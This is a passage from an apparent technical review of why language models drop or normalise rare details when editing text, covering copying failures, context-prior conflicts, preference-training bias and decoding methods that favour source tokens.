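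In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. On Resisting Correction, accuracy fell as the models got larger and then rose again, though the largest model was still not clearly more accurate than the smallest.

Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain a distracting second task, which here would be fixing the sentence. They think small models can't do either task, so they guess, while medium-sized models do the distracting task and large models learn to ignore it. The last two steps are plausible, but the first doesn't fit Resisting Correction well, because the small models generally copied the typo and didn't need to guess.

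The decline was steeper in two series of models trained further on human judgments. Anthropic's series was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI's FeedME series was trained on model outputs that people had rated highly. This is one of the few direct signs that such training could make unwanted correction worse, perhaps because raters tend to prefer familiar text.

However, the evidence has two weaknesses. Anthropic's models were trained for dialogue, but the contest gave them plain text, which may have affected their scores. And FeedME didn't compare pairs of outputs, so it isn't preference training in the usual sense.

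In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) retested Resisting Correction on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 with different amounts of reasoning. The results were more encouraging, with all three models improving as they reasoned more.

In Memo Trap, another task from the contest, a model has to end a famous phrase with an unexpected word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". More reasoning helped o4-mini and o3, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

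The retest varied how much the models reasoned, not their size, so it can't show whether larger models still do worse. It does show that a model's tendency to write the expected word can vary, and that reasoning through the request can help the model follow it. All three models now have successors.

### Losing one's place

If improbable text were always harder to copy, random letters would be the hardest text to copy. A random string of 300 lower-case letters has a surprisal of about 1,410 bits (300 × log₂ 26), whereas 300 b's in a row become highly predictable after the first few.

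Current models show the opposite pattern. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but on repetitive strings they often wrote too much or stopped too early. Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's. It also returned an empty answer 112 times, always for a repetitive string.

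In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some of the symbols at random. The flips made the strings less predictable, yet all three models in this test copied more accurately when more of the repeated blocks contained flips.

The researchers also gave models the realistic task of turning a list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list. Many of the measurements came from regular waves, so the same runs of numbers repeated. Every frontier model they tested failed on a substantial fraction of the lists, and longer lists were harder.

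Wen and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing two ways to copy:

- **By position:** To write the 50th symbol, the model looks up the 50th symbol of the source.
- **By context:** The model takes the last few symbols it has written, finds where they occur in the source, and writes whatever comes next there.

Copying by context works well for random strings and most prose, because a sequence of several words or symbols rarely occurs twice. In a repetitive source, the same short sequence occurs in many places, and the model can continue from the wrong one. The researchers examined the internals of a small model they had trained to copy and found that it used a mixture of the two methods. Frontier models may work differently internally, but they fail on long and repetitive strings in the way such a mixture would.

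When a model copies a run of identical letters, it also has to work out when to stop. It gathers information from earlier tokens through attention, which takes a weighted average of what those tokens hold. If they all hold the same thing, the average barely changes however the weights are spread, so it gives the model little information about how many letters it has already copied.

Experiments that change how a model represents position support this explanation. Guo and colleagues built small models in which the information passed through attention also records each token's distance from a marker. These models correctly copied every test string of length 2,000. Models that used the same distances only to set the attention weights copied none correctly. On strings of one repeated letter, this second version predicted every letter correctly but never stopped at the right point.

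Wen and colleagues instead gave each token a row number and a column number, so that every copied symbol lines up with its original in the row above. A one-layer model trained this way on strings of up to 100 symbols could copy strings about 1,000 times as long. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on copying without changing how it represents position didn't remove the failures.

When a model loses its place in the source, the resulting error can look just like a preference for typical content. Suppose a protocol has ten incubation steps, nine lasting 10 minutes and the seventh lasting 11. After writing "Incubate at 37 °C for", a model that copies by matching the preceding words finds ten matches in the source, nine of them followed by "10 minutes". If it picks the wrong match, it will probably write 10.

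A variant of the matched-pair test could distinguish the two causes. In a second version of the protocol, nine steps would last 11 minutes and one would last 10. A model that mixes up the steps would tend to change the single 10 to 11, whereas a model biased toward typical durations would change some of the 11s to 10.

It is unclear how often a model loses its place in ordinary editing. Guo and colleagues' test counts a copy as a failure if a single character is wrong, which is a harsh standard for a long string. In DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of repeated edits to work documents, repetitive files lost less than prose did. The risk is probably serious in long tables, genetic sequences and lists of nearly identical steps, and minor in ordinary prose.

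The success with random strings also shows that low probability alone doesn't stop a model from copying. But a random string has no obvious correction, whereas "prios" could easily be corrected to "priors". The details most at risk may therefore be those that closely resemble something more common, such as 11 minutes or a rare surname one letter away from a common one.

### When the source contradicts what the model has learned

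A detail in the source can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Researchers study this by giving a model a document that contradicts a fact it probably learned, then asking about that fact.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, split into three equal groups by their subjects' Wikipedia page views. Each document was a single sentence with a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In one condition, the model saw the sentence and the question together. In another, it first answered from memory, then saw the sentence in the next turn and answered again. The table shows how often, in percent, each model adopted the document's answer for the least-known and best-known subjects.

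| Model | Document alone, least known | Document alone, best known | After own answer, least known | After own answer, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

Better-known facts were harder for a document to override, as we would expect if stronger priors take stronger evidence to overturn. For most of the models, though, this was true only after they had stated their own answer. When given only the document, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time, however well known the subject was. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, though some of its resistance was reasonable because a few of the false sentences were absurd. One named an Assyrian king as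 the father of the politician Rand Paul.

The prompt's instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, the models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the same documents 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Most editing resembles the first condition, because the user supplies a text before the model has given an answer of its own. But a long chat can recreate the second. For example, a user might ask how long to incubate a sample, get the answer 10 minutes, and then paste in a protocol that says 11 minutes and ask for a polish. The model's earlier answer might make it more likely to change the number. This is a prediction, because Jeripity Venkata tested factual questions, not edits.

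The text around a detail also affects whether a model keeps it. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies that seem to disagree. In one, researchers replaced only the answer in a passage, and models kept to their own answer about 47% of the time. In the other, models were given fluent passages written to support the new answer, and they followed them about 96% of the time. He attributes the difference to the rest of the first kind of passage, which still fits the original answer. If so, an unusual detail should be safer when the text around it supports it, as "not sucrose" supports "trehalose".

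How closely a model follows a passage also depends on the task. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave six models passages that either agreed with the model's beliefs or contradicted them. Contradictions had little effect when the task was to extract a sentence word for word. When the models had to answer from the passage in a way that usually required rephrasing or inference, all six did worse on passages that contradicted their beliefs, even though the prompt told them to ignore those beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages it agreed with.

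Some of those implausible passages were very strange, such as one that attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. A correct but unusual laboratory method is much easier to believe, so the 31 points probably overstate the risk to it. The contrast between the tasks is more useful than the size of the gap. It suggests that a model is more likely to keep a surprising detail when it copies the sentence than when it restates the point in new words, as most summarising and much polishing require.

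The same conflict can distort the grading of edits. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. A model's answer followed the passage, as the task required, but the judge, GPT-4o, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less (kappa 0.79) than the humans agreed with each other (0.90). A judge that makes this mistake could mark down an editor for keeping an odd detail and approve one that replaced it with the expected version.

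## Does preference training make the problem worse?

Preference training could make an AI editor lose more rare detail, because there is good evidence that the people who compare outputs tend to pick the more familiar one. This tendency may not carry over to edits, where the model's most probable wording also depends on the source text. The few studies that compare models before and after preference training have mixed results.

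### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias: raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They point to psychological research showing that people like things they have met before and find easily processed text more truthful. In their model, a rater's reward for a response has two main parts:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the response)

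The probability is the one a base model assigns to the response given the prompt, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, familiar wording gets no bonus.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 selected pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. An increase of one standard deviation in a response's log-probability advantage raised its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42 to 47%.

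Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality, though. The more probable one may also have been clearer or better organised, in which case preferring it was not a bias.

The bias also looks weakest for summaries. The researchers took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and counted how often a base model gave the preferred response the higher probability. Across five base models, the rate was 51.6 to 56.4% for summaries and 56.2 to 61.7% for the other three datasets. Guessing would give 50%, and the lowest rate is within sampling error of that.

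### How training amplifies the bias

Preference training normally balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point, which researchers call the reference model:

objective = average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The best solution to this objective has a known form:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

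When the reward includes the typicality term, that term turns into an extra power of the reference probability:

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

The exponent is above 1 whenever α is positive. Suppose two wordings are equally good, the reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and α equals β, so the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.01, which rescale to 98.8% and 1.2%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would have the same effect, but here training has built the change into the model.

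The less probable wording can still win if it is better by a large enough margin. Without the bias, its advantage in true quality has to exceed β × ln 9, or about 2.2β. With an exponent of 2, the required margin doubles to β × ln 81, or about 4.4β. But a rater who doesn't check the source may see no difference in quality between "11 minutes" and "10 minutes".

The size of the exponent in practice is unclear, because the estimate of α uses the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole response. Suppose β is 0.1 and a response has 200 tokens. If 0.57 were the weight on the total, the exponent would be 1 + 0.57 ÷ 0.1, or 6.7. If it is the weight on the average, the exponent is 1 + 0.57 ÷ (0.1 × 200), or about 1.03. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the bias exists, but not that it sharpens a model's probabilities very much.

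### Does the argument apply to editing?

In an editing task, the source is part of the prompt, so the reference probability in the formula is the probability given the source, not the prior. If the source has raised "trehalose" to 90% and left "sucrose" at 10%, an exponent of 2 raises "trehalose" to 98.8%. The same exponent makes "trehalose" less likely only if "sucrose" is still the more likely word given the source.

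Sharpening should therefore make a model more likely to keep the details it usually copies correctly and more likely to lose the others. For a single choice between two words, sharpening wouldn't affect greedy decoding, because raising both probabilities to the same power doesn't change which is larger.

But this assumes that raters reward wording that is probable *given the source*. The psychological explanations concern text that is familiar in general. A rater who has only skimmed the source may prefer "sucrose" because it is the more common word. The bias would then reward the prior:

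new probability ∝ probability with the source × prior^(α/β)

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that "sucrose" has a prior 100 times that of "trehalose", and that α again equals β. Even if the source has raised "trehalose" to 90%, training would lower it to about 8%:

0.9 × 1 ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) ≈ 0.08

So the same bias could protect a rare detail or nearly eliminate it, depending on which kind of familiarity raters reward. Zhang and colleagues measured only the probability given the prompt, and no study seems to have separated the two kinds of familiarity for editing tasks. Raters who carefully compare each output with the source should be less likely to reward the kind that eliminates rare details.

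### Less variety is not less faithfulness

Much of the evidence against preference training concerns the variety of a model's outputs, but a model can lose variety and still keep every detail of a source.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between two options, picking the first 70% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it always picked the first. It could describe the 70/30 split accurately, so it still had the information but had lost the ability to vary its answers. When they told it to output 5 every time, it did so without error. Most editing is closer to this second request, because a temperature given in the source text has only one correct value.

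Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each training stage of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including three summarisation tasks. In the Instruct version, which answers without a reasoning trace, direct preference optimisation reduced variety most on summaries and code reasoning. But the trained models' summaries also had much higher win rates when GPT-4.1 mini judged them, at 83 to 95% on two sets of news articles, compared with 26 to 48% for the base model.

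That is evidence that training as a whole improves summaries, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage. It also doesn't show that the summaries kept more detail, because Karouzos and colleagues didn't count details and AI judges often miss omissions.

### Supervised fine-tuning does much of the narrowing

People often blame preference training for changes that began earlier. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of 7-billion-parameter models write short stories at each stage of training. They measured how predictable the stories were to a base model from the other family, so that no model scored its own writing. Almost all of the increase in predictability came during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training slightly reversed it.

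The table combines their results with those of the two previous studies. The first four rows are percentages of the base model's value. The last row is an error score from 0 to 1, averaged over five random-choice tasks.

| What the study measured | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of meaning, Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
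| Variety of meaning, Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Surprisal of stories, OLMo-2 (Nik Khah and Bahreini) | 100 | 91 | 93 | 92 |
| Surprisal of stories, Zephyr (Nik Khah and Bahreini) | 100 | 75 | 76 | – |
| Error in random choices, OLMo-2 (Jang and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Preference training clearly makes Olmo 3 Instruct's outputs less varied, but it hardly changes Olmo 3 Think's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the training data. Think's supervised fine-tuning used the outputs of only two other models, which left little variety for preference training to remove. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built Instruct from Think's fine-tuned version.

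Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar split between training stages in tasks such as picking a random digit. Base models gave very different answers depending on how the request was phrased. After supervised fine-tuning, the phrasing hardly mattered, and the answers followed a pattern that one of the phrasings had already produced in the base model. The later stages mostly made the likeliest answers in that pattern even more likely. This is close to what the typicality formula predicts, but it doesn't show that raters' bias was the cause.

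Fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce variety, either. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models on survey answers and on people's solutions to programming problems. Some models began with less variety than people and others with more, but with enough human examples they moved towards the human level. Supervised fine-tuning on careful human edits might therefore teach a model to edit the way those people do, including how much they keep.

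### Preference collapse and vocabulary collapse

Preference training can exaggerate a majority view even without typicality bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that the standard objective does this even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a summary that rounds a dose, 30% prefer one that gives it exactly, and the reference model finds the two equally likely. In the usual mathematical model of comparisons, exp(reward) is then 7/3 times as large for the rounded version. Training divides the reward by β, which raises that ratio to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, the ratio becomes (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, and the trained model rounds the dose 99.98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. Stopping training early reduces the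 effect but doesn't remove it.

Preference training amplifies whatever the majority prefers. If 70% of raters wanted the exact dose, the same training would make the model keep it almost every time. The effect on rare detail therefore depends on whether most raters notice when it is missing.

Vocabulary collapse is a different failure from replacing rare words with common ones. For *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank responses about driving. On new lists of responses, the model put the best one first 99.5% of the time, but almost all the text it generated degenerated into repeating the fragment "textt".

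The cause was a shift in the model's internal states that affected good and bad responses almost equally. Because the training only compares responses with one another, the shift barely affected the loss and kept growing until one token dominated. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed under this type of training. The dominant token had usually ranked far below the most likely ones in the base model, so the collapse was not a drift towards typical wording. Standard direct preference optimisation also produced a shift, but no collapse.

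Li and colleagues mention another effect that is more relevant to editing. Ren and Sutherland had earlier found that when training lowers the probability of rejected responses, some of that probability can move to tokens the base model already favoured. This could make wording more typical even if raters had no typicality bias.

### Reward models like both vagueness and jargon

A reward model can also have biases that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

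In the pairs that tested vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the majority human preference more than half the time, because the models favored vague answers much more than people did. In one of the paper's examples, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that it "helps with weight" and "supports health". Training an editor with a reward model that prefers the vague answer could well lead it to broaden claims.

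However, the reward models' preferences also differed from people's on more than half of the pairs for jargon, again because the models scored it too highly. That bias pushes towards rarer words, but it wouldn't necessarily protect a source's own terms, since an editor could raise its score by replacing "trehalose" with "a saccharide milieu". Both results come from questions without a source document, so they don't show how the same reward models would score an edit.

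The training data partly explains why the reward models score jargon highly. In pairs where only one response contained jargon, human raters chose that response 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have greatly amplified this slight preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained a reward model further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse. Across all five features, this reduced its disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

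### Summaries before and after preference training

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on a source-based task. It compares models that summarise Reddit posts in one sentence. Some were trained on people's overall preferences between summaries, and others on preferences from two automatic measures of factual consistency, using only pairs on which both measures agreed.

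The table gives each model's score on AlignScore, a separate measure of how well the source supports a summary, with 100 as the maximum.

| Model | Starting point | After training on overall preferences | After training on factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

Training on overall preferences lowered the score for all three models, and training on factual consistency raised it. The choice of preferences therefore seems to matter more than preference training itself. *TrueBrief* (2026) likewise found that direct preference optimisation made summaries most faithful when the training pairs were high-quality and covered both contradictions of the source and unsupported additions.

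The evidence against training on overall preferences is weaker than it appears in the table. BART and GPT-J are old models, and Llama 3.2 had already had preference training before the experiment, so its first-column result already reflects that training. On a second measure of consistency, GPT-J improved slightly after training on overall preferences, while the other two models got worse.

AlignScore doesn't penalise omissions, so a summary can score well by making only a few safe claims. When GPT-4o mini compared overall quality, summaries from models trained for factual consistency won only 39 to 43% of comparisons with those from models trained on overall preferences. Its explanations suggest that it preferred summaries with more detail, and that the more consistent ones left details out to avoid mistakes.

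Models trained on overall preferences may therefore have kept more details but gotten more of them wrong, while those trained on factual consistency may have kept fewer details and made fewer errors. Ye and colleagues didn't measure the retention rate, which could have risen or fallen in either case.

### Do trained models follow the source less?

Other studies compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which have had supervised fine-tuning and often preference training. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) gave both kinds of model false statements that contradicted what they had learned. In all three model families, the instruction-tuned models followed a short, unsupported statement less often than the base models did. When the statement came in a coherent passage, both kinds followed it 88 to 100% of the time.

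*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that most base models followed contradictory context at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its instruction-tuned version followed the context considerably more than its base model did.

These results fit the finding that models trained on human judgments decline more steeply on Resisting Correction, the typo-copying test. But the difference nearly disappears in coherent documents, which are what people usually edit. An isolated oddity, such as a strange value in a table, may be at greater risk. Neither comparison can separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning.

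### What if the reward checks the answer?

If raters' tastes are the problem, rewarding correct results should avoid it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested how such a reward changes how much a model relies on its prior versus the evidence. They trained tiny models from scratch on millions of simple games, which let them control the prior exactly.

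In one game, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams. If the lock has changed, only a hammer works. When the lock rarely changes, the best strategy is to try the key again after one failure and switch to the hammer after two. Before reinforcement learning, the models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Afterwards, the figures were 10% and 77%. The training moved both decisions towards the better option, so it did not simply strengthen the familiar choice.

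The result changed when the switch was very rare in the pretraining games. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it, and the models became even less likely to try the hammer. They almost never made the right choice, so the training had almost nothing to reward. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs did learn to switch with four to eight times as much training.

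By analogy, a reward for correct details could quickly improve an editor that keeps "trehalose" in some of its attempts, but do little for one that almost never keeps it. The experiment used a game with two tools, which is very different from a scientific manuscript, and it did not involve preference training. But it is one of the few experiments in which researchers knew both the prior and the right answer.

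### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study that measures how well a model keeps rare details at each stage of its training. Researchers could run one on model families such as OLMo, whose developers release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage.

Researchers could run the same matched pairs through the base, fine-tuned and preference-trained checkpoints. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompt would need a few worked examples of edits. The result of interest is the change in the gap between typical and unusual details. Suppose these invented retention rates came back:

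| Checkpoint | Typical detail kept | Unusual detail kept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96% | 88% | 8 points |
| After preference training | 98% | 86% | 12 points |

Average retention is 92% at both stages, so an ordinary faithfulness score would show no change. But the gap has grown by 4 points, as we would expect if preference training makes the loss of rare detail worse.

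In the earlier example with 200 pairs, the standard error for one gap was about 2.7 points. If the errors at the two checkpoints were independent, the standard error for the change in the gap would be about 3.8 points with 200 pairs, and the study would need roughly 1,400 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting such a small change.

Released checkpoints also differ in their training data and the amount of training, so a growing gap wouldn't prove that raters' preferences caused it. A stronger design would train three copies of one fine-tuned checkpoint. The first would learn from the preferences of raters who saw only the edited texts, and the second from those of raters who checked the same edits against the source. The third would get the same amount of extra supervised fine-tuning. If the gap grew only in the first copy, raters' taste for familiar text would be the likely cause. If it grew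 in both preference-trained copies but not in the third, the training method itself would be a more likely cause.

Running each copy with both greedy decoding and sampling would help explain any change. Sharpening alone should mostly affect sampled edits, whereas a reward for generally familiar words could also affect greedy decoding by changing which word is most likely.

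## What can be done without retraining the model?

Without retraining, people can change how a model chooses words, or have it choose fewer of the words in the edited text. The first approach usually requires the model's word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide access to. The second works with almost any model, and it protects details more reliably when most of the text should stay the same.

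### Dividing out what the model expected

Context-aware decoding favours words that the source has made more probable over words that were probable anyway. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced the method, which works one token at a time:

1. The model reads the instruction, the source and the text it has written so far, and gives every possible next token a probability.
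2. It reads the same input without the source and gives every token a second probability, which is its prior at that point.
3. A program divides each token's probability with the source by its probability without it. It raises the result to the power α and multiplies it by the probability with the source.
4. The program rescales the results to add up to 1, and the decoding procedure picks a token from them.
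5. The chosen token joins both inputs, and the process repeats.

As a formula:

adjusted probability ∝ p(with source) × (p(with source) ÷ p(without source))^α

The user sets the weight α, which is unrelated to the α that measured raters' typicality bias. If the weight is zero, the formula gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model polishing the trehalose protocol has written "in 0.3 M". With the source, it gives "sucrose" a probability of 55% and "trehalose" 45%, so greedy decoding would write the wrong sugar. Without the source, "sucrose" has 60%, "trehalose" has 0.1%, and other words share the rest. With α at 0.5:

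sucrose: 0.55 × (0.55 ÷ 0.60)^0.5 ≈ 0.53

trehalose: 0.45 × (0.45 ÷ 0.001)^0.5 ≈ 9.55

After rescaling, "trehalose" has a probability of about 95%. The source hardly changed the probability of "sucrose" but made "trehalose" 450 times as likely, and the formula gives more weight to words that the source makes more likely. Even an α of 0.04 would put "trehalose" ahead.

The method should help much less with omissions. To keep "not sucrose", the model has to write a comma after "trehalose" instead of a full stop. Suppose the comma's probability is 40% with the source and 30% without it, and the full stop's is 60% and 50%. With α at 0.5, the comma's probability rises only to 41%. Both marks are common with or without the source, so dividing each mark's probability with the source by its probability without it changes little.

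### Results on older models

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which researchers had replaced the correct answer with a different name. LLaMA 30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with α at 1. FLAN-T5 XXL, which had been trained to follow instructions, improved much less, from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on the original passages fell by 3 points.

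Context-aware decoding also improved news summaries. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it raised LLaMA 30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, from 76.8 to 87.8 with α at 0.5. In one example from another news collection, ordinary decoding described a "Westminister actor" who had died "aged 82", including details that were not in the article. The context-aware version named *Glenroe* and *Ballykissangel*, two of the actor's series that the article mentioned.

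Part of the improvement may have come from sharpening the probabilities rather than from dividing out the prior. The formula raises each token's probability given the source to the power 1 + α. With α at 0.5, this alone is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67. The baseline summaries were sampled, so a lower temperature could have improved them too.

*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) removed this advantage by using greedy decoding for both methods. With Llama 3 70B, context-aware decoding then scored slightly lower than ordinary decoding on AlignScore for the CNN and Daily Mail articles (91.0 against 91.4). When the model had to summarise a minor topic from a meeting, context-aware decoding raised the score from 61.2 to 73.6. Minor topics are probably more like rare detail than the main events of a news story are, though the test did not measure how predictable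 their content was.

### When the ordinary word is correct

Context-aware decoding can introduce an unusual word where the source has an ordinary one. Suppose another protocol reads "sucrose, not trehalose". With this source, the model assigns a probability of 95% to "sucrose" and 5% to "trehalose", because the source mentions both. Without the source, the probabilities are the same as before. The table shows the probability that the model writes "trehalose" in each protocol.

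| Source | Ordinary decoding | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trehalose, not sucrose" | 45% | 95% | 99.8% | 92% |
| "sucrose, not trehalose" | 5% | 23% | 62% | 11% |

When α is 1, greedy decoding would write the forbidden sugar in the second protocol. A study that tested only unusual details would miss this error, but a matched-pair test would count it as a lost typical detail.

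Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in real answers. With α set to 1, Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 79.6% on passages that contradicted the usual answer, but fell from 88.2% to 64.0% on passages edited to agree with the model's own answer.

Their alternative, AdaCAD, adjusts the weight at every token. It sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the source, so the weight never exceeds 1. The weight would be 0.42 for the first invented protocol and 0.25 for the second. In the real test, AdaCAD scored 62.8% on contradictory passages and 86.4% on agreeing ones. It avoided most of the harm but achieved only two-fifths of the gain.

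Two later methods try to improve on this compromise. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) compares the normal prompt with two altered versions, one with an unrelated passage and one that keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it. When the passage agreed with the model, the effect of the instruction shrank more than the effect of the passage, so the researchers could amplify the instruction strongly with less risk to ordinary answers. On ordinary passages, the new method made 3.7% of correct answers wrong, compared with 7.1% for context-aware decoding.

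*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first lets the model answer normally. It keeps the answer if it appears in the passage, and otherwise tries up to two replacements generated with contrastive methods. On ordinary passages, this procedure made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong.

The two studies used the same six open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and shared their baseline runs. The table shows the change in score, in points, compared with ordinary sampling.

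| Method | Contradictory passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Two altered prompts | +7.2 | +0.8 |
| Accept or repair | +12.5 | +2.3 |

An AI editor could apply the accept-or-repair idea by writing a normal draft, using a program to compare the draft's numbers and names with the source's, and regenerating only the sentences that don't match. The program would have to look for the source's details in the draft as well as the draft's details in the source, because the second check alone would miss omissions. The published test used short answers, so it doesn't show how well this would work on a whole document.

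### Boosting words from the source

Another approach adds a bonus to every token that appears in the source. Suppose a model gives "11 minutes" a probability of 45% and "10 minutes" 55%, and the bonus multiplies a token's odds by 7. If only 11 appears in the source, its probability rises to about 85%. But the trehalose protocol mentions both sugars, so both would receive the same bonus and "sucrose" would stay ahead.

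*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of this idea. The first gives every source token the same fixed bonus. The second scales the bonus by how much the source changes the model's probabilities, and the third also gives more to tokens that seem relevant at that point. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with FactKB scores in the first two rows and percentages of correct answers in the last two.

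| Test | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD | Fixed bonus | Scaled bonus | Scaled by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 94.6 | 87.7 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 94.3 |
| XSum news summaries | 45.8 | 42.8 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 55.3 |
| Passages that agree with the model | 66.8 | 48.4 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 73.4 |
| Passages that contradict the model | 58.5 | 86.5 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 32.4 |

Boosting did well on summaries but far worse than AdaCAD when the passage contradicted what the model had learned, which is the situation most like a rare detail competing with a common one. The comparison leaves out ordinary decoding, so we can't tell how much boosting helps. AdaCAD scored 48.4% on passages that agreed with what the model had learned, far below the 86.4% in its own paper. That paper used a larger model and greedy decoding, so results from the different set-ups aren't interchangeable.

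A third option is to check each word before the model adds it to the text. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, trained a small model to judge whether a source supports an unfinished sentence, and used it to penalise unsupported next words. The larger model that writes the summary needs no retraining. In their example, the larger model gives a higher probability to "Jeremy" as a footballer's first name, but the penalty leads it to choose "Nicky", the name in the source.

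The method raised the share of supported sentences in XSum summaries from 81.5% to 87.0% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and generation took 1.4 times as long. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the share was 74.8% with the method, compared with 70.1% for context-aware decoding and 66.7% for ordinary decoding.

This check should catch many substitutions but miss most broadening. A source that specifies 0.3 M trehalose supports the phrase "a sugar solution", so the checker should accept it. The check could even encourage vague wording, since a vague claim is easier to support than an exact one.

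### Computing costs and unreliable sources

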